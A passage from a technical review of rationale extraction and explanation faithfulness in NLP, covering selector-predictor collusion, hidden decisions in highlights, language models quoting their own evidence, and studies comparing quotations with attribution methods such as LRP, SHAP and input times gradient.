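Another approach is to test the rationales on a network that never learned the code. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, train a classifier on full texts, keep it fixed, and train the selector to choose rationales that it also classifies correctly. Because the classifier is fixed, it cannot learn a new meaning for a full stop. They argue that the additional networks in earlier remedies can pick up the selector's bias because they train together with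 it.

They also found that the 2016 design's predictor sometimes classified rationales well but full reviews badly. This suggests that a developer can check an existing model by running its predictor on full reviews. In the toy case, nearly every full review contains both punctuation marks, so the predictor would have no basis for choosing a label. A bad result does not prove collusion, though, because a predictor trained on short rationales may be unable to handle long texts.

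*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduces a related test, EVAL-X, which uses a predictor trained to estimate the label from any subset of the input, not just the subsets one selector chooses. If a rationale's own predictor gets the label right from it but the EVAL-X predictor does not, the choice of words itself was probably conveying the label.

The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues adds an attacker, a second selector that selects text to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can make it mislabel a negative review by selecting just the full stop. The predictor then has to learn to give each label a probability of 0.5 for whatever the attacker selects.

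One difficulty is that negative reviews can contain real praise, which the attacker can also select. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector finds a certain kind of praise, and P₂ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker finds it. The predictor's probability of "positive" for this praise then settles at

1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂).

If P₁ is 0.8 and P₂ is 0.2, the result is 0.90. If the two are equal, it is 0.75, so the predictor still gives the right label. Liu and colleagues present this as reassurance that the attacker doesn't prevent the model from using real evidence. But the same formula applies to a full stop that occurs in every review. P₁ and P₂ are then both 1, and the predictor still gives "positive" a probability of 0.75. A code is therefore still possible with the attacker, though it is less rewarding than strong evidence, since the loss is 0.29 at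 a probability of 0.75 and 0.11 at 0.90.

The method seems to have worked fairly well. The attacker was very successful against the standard 2016 design but succeeded only about half the time against a predictor trained to resist it. On the appearance task, with about 10 percent of the text selected, token F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8. Adding the attacker to FR also raised its score, from 50.8 to 57.7, so sharing an encoder had not solved the whole problem. All the text experiments used the same random seed, so it is hard to tell how much individual results would vary.

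### Meaningful words can hide a decision too

All these remedies try to make the selector choose informative words. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is not enough. In another of their examples, a classifier again reads the full text and predicts the label. The selector then keeps the three most positive words in the text if the prediction is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative. A predictor reads those words and gives the matching label. A new selector could learn to imitate the first two steps, and the result would look like an ordinary select-then-predict model.

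The selected words would look sensible to a person, and a fixed full-text classifier would probably agree with the label. But the label was decided before the words were selected, so Zheng and colleagues want people to understand how the selector works before accepting its rationales as explanations.

They tested how predictably two selectors, the 2016 design and the HardKuma model, behaved on sentences from film reviews. They replaced one word in a sentence with a similar one, such as "writer" with "author", and considered only cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The rationale changed in 23 percent of these cases for the 2016 design and 34 percent for HardKuma. With HardKuma, more than 70 percent of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

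Graduate students with knowledge of machine learning then studied ten examples and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They were right in 45 of 80 cases, about as often as if they had guessed. This is good evidence that people cannot easily predict which words these selectors will choose, but not that the selectors use a code. A small change in wording could alter a selector's choice because several words support the label about equally well.

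### What readers take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a highlight can be faithful in the narrow sense, because the predictor received only the highlighted words, and still mislead readers who assume the model chose those words for a certain purpose.

A reader can naturally interpret a highlight in two ways. It may be a summary, which the model made before deciding and which contains everything it needed, or it may be evidence, which the model selected to support an answer it had already chosen. Select-then-predict models seem to offer a summary, but if the selector has already made a hidden decision, the highlight may leave out the real reason. The highlight may not be supporting evidence either, since the selected tokens may be an arbitrary code for the label.

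When the choice of words can carry the label, a highlight may be little help to someone who wants to dispute a decision. In an example invented by Jacovi and Goldberg, a long review of a book holder mentions that it is strong, a little too expensive and rather large. One model highlights only the word "nice" and predicts "positive", so a reader cannot tell whether the product's strength influenced the decision. Another model highlights many of the good and bad points, and its predictor appears to have weighed them. This highlight is more useful, but the model's design does not guarantee that the selector was neutral.

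One way to keep collusion between the selector and the classifier from affecting the label is to have the classifier predict it from the full text before any words are selected. The selector then looks for words that support this label, and the classifier runs again on those words alone to confirm that it gives the same answer. However, any part of the text may have contributed to the original decision, so the reader knows only that the highlighted words are enough to produce the same label.

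Zheng and colleagues prefer rationales that come before the prediction rather than after it. They also object to running a classifier on partial text that it has not learned to handle. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this problem by also training the classifier on randomly masked texts.

### What this implies for ExPred

These studies did not test ExPred, so applying their findings to it requires inference. Two features of its design should make an arbitrary code unlikely. Its selector learns from human rationales, and people rarely mark a lone comma as the reason for a verdict. If the selector gives an unmarked comma a probability of 0.90, that token adds 2.3 to the loss before weighting. The second BERT model also starts training only after the selector has finished, so the two cannot reinforce a code together. Carton and colleagues likewise associate the risk of leakage between the networks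 with end-to-end training.

A hidden decision is more likely because the selector relies on an encoder trained to predict the label from the whole text. Human supervision may even encourage it. Annotators mark the reasons for the correct verdict, so in a mixed film review they mark the praise if the verdict is positive and the complaints if it is negative. To imitate them, the selector has to predict the verdict first. In the running example, marking "superb" and leaving out "drags" makes sense only if the review as a whole is positive. The second model then receives little except praise, so its prediction is almost settled. This should matter less on FEVER, where the same sentence may be the relevant evidence whether it supports or refutes the claim.

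Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example of a selector trained on human rationales. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but people would not mark that word as a reason. It therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor as the rationale. The predictor gives the wrong label, and the highlight makes the error look like an innocent misunderstanding. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive, even though "Iran" was never in the rationale.

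ExPred could make the same kind of mistake. To test whether the pattern of selection conveys the label, an experimenter could replace every selected word with the same neutral word and train a classifier on the result. If the classifier predicted ExPred's labels better than chance, the positions of the selected words would contain information about the label, though ExPred's second model might not use it. Changing unselected words and running both stages again could reveal whether those words affect the label through the selection. If changing "Iran" altered the selection and reversed the label, "disappointed" would not be the full reason for the original prediction, even though it was the word the second model received.

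## Language models that quote evidence for their own labels

ExPred's final label comes from a network that receives only the selected words. By contrast, when a language model classifies a review and quotes the words that support its answer, it writes the label and the quotations as one piece of text, token by token, with no separate output for a mask. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the instruction, the review and everything it has written so far.

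For the running example, the model might write:

> positive, because of "superb acting" and "enjoyed"

A program has to turn these quotations into a mask before it can compare them with a human rationale. The review contains "enjoyed", but it contains "superb" and "acting" only as separate words, not as the phrase "superb acting". If the program accepts only exact phrases, the mask contains just "enjoyed", and token F1 against the four human-marked words is 0.40. If it looks up each word separately, the mask also contains "superb" and "acting", and token F1 is 0.57. A quoted "the" would be ambiguous, because the word occurs twice in the review.

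### Early models trained to quote

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained the language model T5 to write an explanation after its label. The model learned to do this when the input began with "explain", producing text such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". For Movie Reviews and MultiRC, the explanations in the training data were the passages people had marked. The researchers matched each passage the model wrote to the input and ignored any that did not occur there, which they say was rare.

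The largest version had a token F1 of 76.9 on MultiRC. When the researchers marked some of the examples themselves, they scored 51.8. They doubt that the model's explanations were better than theirs, and think it had learned quirks of the dataset's annotations. They also warn that such a model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

*FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2021) addressed invented quotations by numbering the sentences in the input. The model writes, for example, "False explanation: S2 explanation: S3", and a program replaces each marker with the sentence it stands for. The model can still name a sentence that doesn't exist, but a program can easily detect this. It happened in 4 percent of a sample of 50 imperfect rationales.

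Markers were also easier to learn than full quotations. They raised token F1 from 70.7 to 83.4 on FEVER and from 29.3 to 57.5 on Movie Reviews. On MultiRC, WT5 had a token F1 of 0 when trained on fewer than 10,000 annotated examples, while FiD-Ex reached 69.8 with 2,000.

The markers guarantee that the quoted evidence comes from the input text, but not that the model used it to choose the label. Lakhotia and colleagues did not measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency, because they aimed to give users evidence for checking the label.

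### Asking for the rationale before or after the label

Nothing in a language model's architecture makes the label depend on the quoted words, but the order in which it writes them affects what they can show. If x is the instruction together with the text, y the label and r the quoted rationale, the probability of a complete answer is

p(y | x) · p(r | x, y) if the label comes first, and

p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) if the rationale comes first.

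When a model writes the label before the quotation, the label can influence the quotation but not the reverse. If an experimenter changed the recorded label of the running example to "negative" and asked for evidence, the model would probably quote "The plot drags". The quotation can still be faithful if the words that led to the label also guide the choice of quotation, but putting the label first does not ensure this.

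When the rationale comes first, it can influence the label, but the model may also ignore it. To test this, an experimenter could replace the quotation "superb" with "The plot drags" and let the model finish its answer. If the probability of "positive" fell from 0.90 to 0.50, that would show that the label depends partly on the quotation, and if it stayed the same, that would show that the model is relying on the review itself.

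A developer who wants a stronger guarantee that the label depends on the quotations can run the model twice, giving it only the quotations the second time. This amounts to a select-then-predict model, with the same risk that the first run chooses a label and then selects quotations to match it.

Asking a model for an explanation can also change the label it gives. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which asking for explanations made a model's predictions less accurate. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the rationale in a separate prompt, after the model has given the label.

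In 2023, Shiyuan Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT label film review sentences and explain its labels, with the explanation either before or after the label. According to Brandl and Eberle's summary, no explanation method was clearly the most faithful, and the explanations differed considerably between methods.

### Quotations compared with human rationales

Brandl and Eberle published the first version of their comparison in 2024. They used film review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, and English news articles that people had annotated for signs of forced labour. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral, none of which were specially trained for these tasks. Each model first classified a text, and the researchers asked it for the words that supported its label only if the label was correct.

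This restriction makes the comparison with people fairer, because human rationales support the correct label. But it leaves out the models' mistakes, where a misleading rationale could do the most harm. On one type of forced labour, "abuse of vulnerability", the models were right only 39 to 65 percent of the time.

Without a limit on the length of its rationales, the model returned about 80 percent of the words in a film review sentence, while people had marked about 30 percent. The researchers therefore told the models how many words people had marked in each sentence, but the models did not always keep to that number.

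For comparison, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a post-hoc method that passes the score for the label backward through the network and divides it among the input tokens. They kept as many top-scoring tokens as people had marked.

On the English sentences, Cohen's κ between the models' quotations and the human rationales was 0.53 to 0.60 for three models and 0.32 to 0.35 for Mixtral. LRP's selections agreed little or not at all with the human rationales. On the longer news articles, κ for the quotations ranged from 0.06 to 0.16 for "abuse of vulnerability" and from 0.24 to 0.44 for "physical and sexual violence". Violence is probably easier because articles about it contain distinctive words such as "harassment".

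However, when Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness by masking the marked words and measuring the probability of the correct label, quotations, human rationales and LRP did about equally well overall. Which did best depended on the task and model. LRP usually gave its highest scores to the instructions, such as the question or the definition of the class, rather than to the text itself.

The 2026 version of the study covers Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral, and adds a third task, checking claims about climate change, in which the model gives its rationale before the label. It also shows that measured faithfulness depends on the order in which the researchers remove the quoted words. Quotations looked most faithful when the researchers removed the word with the greatest effect on the label at each step, and less faithful when they removed words in random order. The first procedure uses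 the model's output to choose each word, so some of the apparent faithfulness comes from the ranking and not from the quotation.

Post-hoc attribution again gave more weight to structural and formatting tokens. These tokens may affect a language model's output, but highlighting them does not help readers see what in the text supports the label.

### Prompting and attribution before and after fine-tuning

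Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, reached a less favourable conclusion about quotations. They used e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of short biographies labelled by medical occupation, and compared quotations with attention, gradients and input times gradient. Unlike an earlier study by Andreas Madsen and colleagues, they kept misclassified texts in the analysis. Such texts can make up more than half of a dataset.

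Before fine-tuning, the open models did little better than guessing on e-SNLI and FEVER. Some gave nearly every text the same label, so removing evidence could have little effect. Mistral's e-SNLI labels all stayed the same even when Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of the input. They therefore fine-tuned the models on labels and repeated the tests.

The table shows the percentage of times masking changed Llama 3's label, before and after fine-tuning. A higher figure suggests a more faithful rationale. The researchers limited every method except "all words" to the number of words that people had marked.

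| Masked words | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 18.0 → 28.3 | 12.7 → 8.7 | 4.5 → 0.9 |
| Words quoted by the model | 15.3 → 22.3 | 1.3 → 11.3 | 36.9 → 16.1 |
| Input times gradient | 22.7 → 46.0 | 16.3 → 14.0 | 28.8 → 18.8 |
| Human rationale | 24.0 → 51.0 | 1.3 → 18.0 | 40.5 → 22.3 |
| All words | 79.0 → 81.3 | 1.3 → 29.7 | 67.6 → 73.2 |

After fine-tuning, the best attribution method beat the quotations for every model and dataset. On e-SNLI, Llama 3's quoted words mattered even less than random ones. But before fine-tuning, Llama 3's quotations changed more labels than attribution did on MedicalBios, where the models did well from the start. After fine-tuning, attribution led there by about three biographies.

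Agreement with people was also mixed. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3's quotations had a token F1 of 60.0 on MedicalBios, compared with 45.6 for input times gradient. On FEVER, they scored 28.8, below the 33.9 for random words. Fine-tuning on e-SNLI raised the score for input times gradient from 44.6 to 49.2 but lowered the score for quotations from 43.1 to 30.0. Fine-tuning trained the model only to give labels, which may have made it worse at following the instruction to list words.

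Fayyaz and colleagues note that a model sometimes lists the wrong number of words or words that are not in the text. If it lists too few usable words, the experimenter masks less text than with attribution, which would put quotations at a disadvantage in the masking test.

GPT-4 Turbo's quotations agreed most closely with people's, with token F1 scores of 52.5 on e-SNLI, 43.2 on FEVER and 60.8 on MedicalBios. The researchers could not compare these quotations with attention or gradients, because those methods require access to the network's internal values.

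### Removing keywords from Portuguese hate speech

In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026) also found that post-hoc methods did better. They used 7,000 Instagram comments, half of them offensive, and asked Llama 3 and Gemma 3 to label each comment and then list the words that justified the label. They deleted these words and had the same model classify the comment again.

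They applied LIME and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) to two other classifiers, a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. The table shows how many percentage points each classifier's F1 fell after the deletion. For LIME, SHAP and random words, it uses the setting with the largest drop.

| Classifier | Random words | Human rationale | LIME | SHAP | Model's own list |
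|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 19 | 25 | 28 | 39 | – |
| XGBoost | 18 | 27 | 28 | 37 | – |
| Llama 3 | – | – | – | – | 21 |
| Gemma 3 | – | – | – | – | 22 |

The results don't support Carvalho and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP and LIME give more faithful explanations than language models do. As the empty cells indicate, no classifier was tested with both kinds of explanation, so the difference may lie in the classifiers. A language model trained on vast amounts of text may be better at recognizing an insult from the remaining words than a random forest trained on word counts. The language models also have no random baseline, so it is unclear whether a drop of 21 points is large for Llama 3.

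The methods also deleted different amounts of text. The random baseline removed up to seven words from comments that average 12 to 15 words. SHAP selected about 12 words on average for the random forest, most of a typical comment, while the language models listed only about 2.5 to 4. If a deletion left too little text, the researchers counted the comment as not offensive, which would also lower F1.

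### Why the comparisons disagree

The three studies differ in several ways that could affect the results.

| | Fayyaz and colleagues | Brandl and Eberle (2024) | Carvalho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts tested | All | Correctly labelled ones | All |
| Classifier that attribution explains | The model that writes the quotations | The model that writes the quotations | Other classifiers |
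| Effect measured | Share of labels that change | Probability of the correct label | F1 |
| More faithful method | Attribution, after fine-tuning | Neither consistently | SHAP and LIME |

The choice of measure alone can reverse a ranking. If masking lowers the probability of a label from 0.95 to 0.60, Brandl and Eberle record a large effect, but Fayyaz and colleagues record none because the label stays the same. If the probability drops from 0.52 to 0.48 with two possible labels, Brandl and Eberle record a small effect, while Fayyaz and colleagues record a changed label.

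The attribution methods differ as well. If LRP gives its highest scores to the instructions, its ranking of the words in the text may be uninformative, so quotations will compare well with it. The gradient methods in the study by Fayyaz and colleagues did better after fine-tuning made the label depend on the text.

The plausibility results are easier to reconcile. The models' quotations closely matched the words people marked in film review sentences and medical biographies, which are short texts that the models classified well. The match was poor when the text was long or the model could hardly do the task. A model that does a task well can probably also predict which words a person would mark, whether or not its own label depended on them.

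*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP with sentence rankings from language models on long teaching transcripts, using matched deletion tests. The matching should reduce the problem of unequal deletions, but the SHAP scores again come from a separate model.

Most of the models in these comparisons are small, and even GPT-4 Turbo is far behind the frontier models of late 2026. Newer models should follow instructions about length and format more reliably and may choose more plausible quotations. It is less certain that their quotations would be more faithful, since a stronger model can infer the label from the text that remains after the quotation is removed.

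### Explanations for right and wrong labels

Brandl and Eberle's restriction to correct labels leaves open how explanations change when the model is wrong. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, examined this with DeepSeek-R1, which wrote a label and a free-text explanation for each of about 100,000 texts. Patil trained linear classifiers on the same tasks and used them to find the words in each text that counted most for or against a class. A word's contribution is

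TF-IDF(word, text) × β(word, class),

where TF-IDF is a word count that gives rarer words more weight, and β is the coefficient the classifier has learned. Patil then measured what share of the five strongest words on each side appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. The table shows the results with logistic regression as the linear classifier.

| Dataset | Supporting words, label right | Supporting words, label wrong | Opposing words, label right | Opposing words, label wrong |
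|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology (types of entity) | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| AG News (topics) | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

When the label was wrong, the explanations mentioned fewer supporting words and more opposing ones. Patil describes the contributions as relative to the class that the linear classifier predicts, so these explanations may still be consistent with their own labels. Suppose the linear classifier correctly labels the running example "positive", while DeepSeek-R1 labels it "negative" and explains that the plot drags. "Drags" then counts as an opposing word, although it is a sensible reason for DeepSeek-R1's label.

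The results therefore suggest that explanations follow the label, whether it is right or wrong. They are weaker evidence of what produced the label. Patil presents the measure as agreement with outside evidence, not faithfulness. In a removal test on AG News, the linear classifier's words were only weakly linked to DeepSeek-R1's decisions. Accuracy was 84.8 percent after removing the supporting words and 85.4 percent after removing random words. Removing the opposing words had a clearer effect, raising accuracy to 87.7 percent.

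*Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a similar result for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The models' explanations largely agreed with human judgment but were not fully faithful to the models' actual reasoning.

### Whether removal tests suit language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that self-explanations are "questionably faithful" because a language model has no access to the process that produced its label. It writes the explanation by the same kind of next-token prediction that produced the label. But they consider the usual removal tests unreliable for language models.

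A label can change after the quoted words are deleted even if the model did not rely on them. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, though Carvalho and colleagues and Fayyaz and colleagues reduced this problem by using settings that make the output as repeatable as possible. Small changes, such as a missing comma, can also alter the label. Deleting random words provides a baseline for comparison. If deleting the quoted words changes no more labels than deleting random ones, the test gives no evidence that the quoted words mattered more than others.

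A third objection, which is harder to answer, is that a language model may keep predicting a sentiment after an experimenter has removed every word that expresses one, or refuse to answer because the text no longer makes sense. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that an unchanged label can be evidence against an explanation, because the model could evidently predict the label without the words it cited. But a label can also stay the same because other words in the text support it.

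Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging explanations by whether they help people make decisions. For instance, a language model could give a doctor evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. A quoted test result is useful here because the doctor can check it in the patient's record. The researchers still maintain that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe, so they want this test to complement faithfulness.

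### Training models to give more faithful explanations

Developers can also train a model to cite the words that influenced its label. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses an attribution method to find the word that most influenced the model's own prediction, then trains the model to name that word when asked for an explanation. The training loss covers only the explanation, not the label. The paper calls these training examples "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has fully faithful explanations to train on.

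This resembles multi-task training on human rationales, except that an attribution method replaces the human annotator. The model learns to predict which word the method would choose, so it may also learn the method's mistakes. The training can also change the model's labels, since both tasks use the same parameters. An experimenter would have to run the attribution method again on the trained model to check whether the words the model names still influence its labels.

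In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) likewise trained language models to give explanations that better match their decisions. They report that the improvement extended to other domains, and that fine-tuning on the same data did not produce comparable gains.
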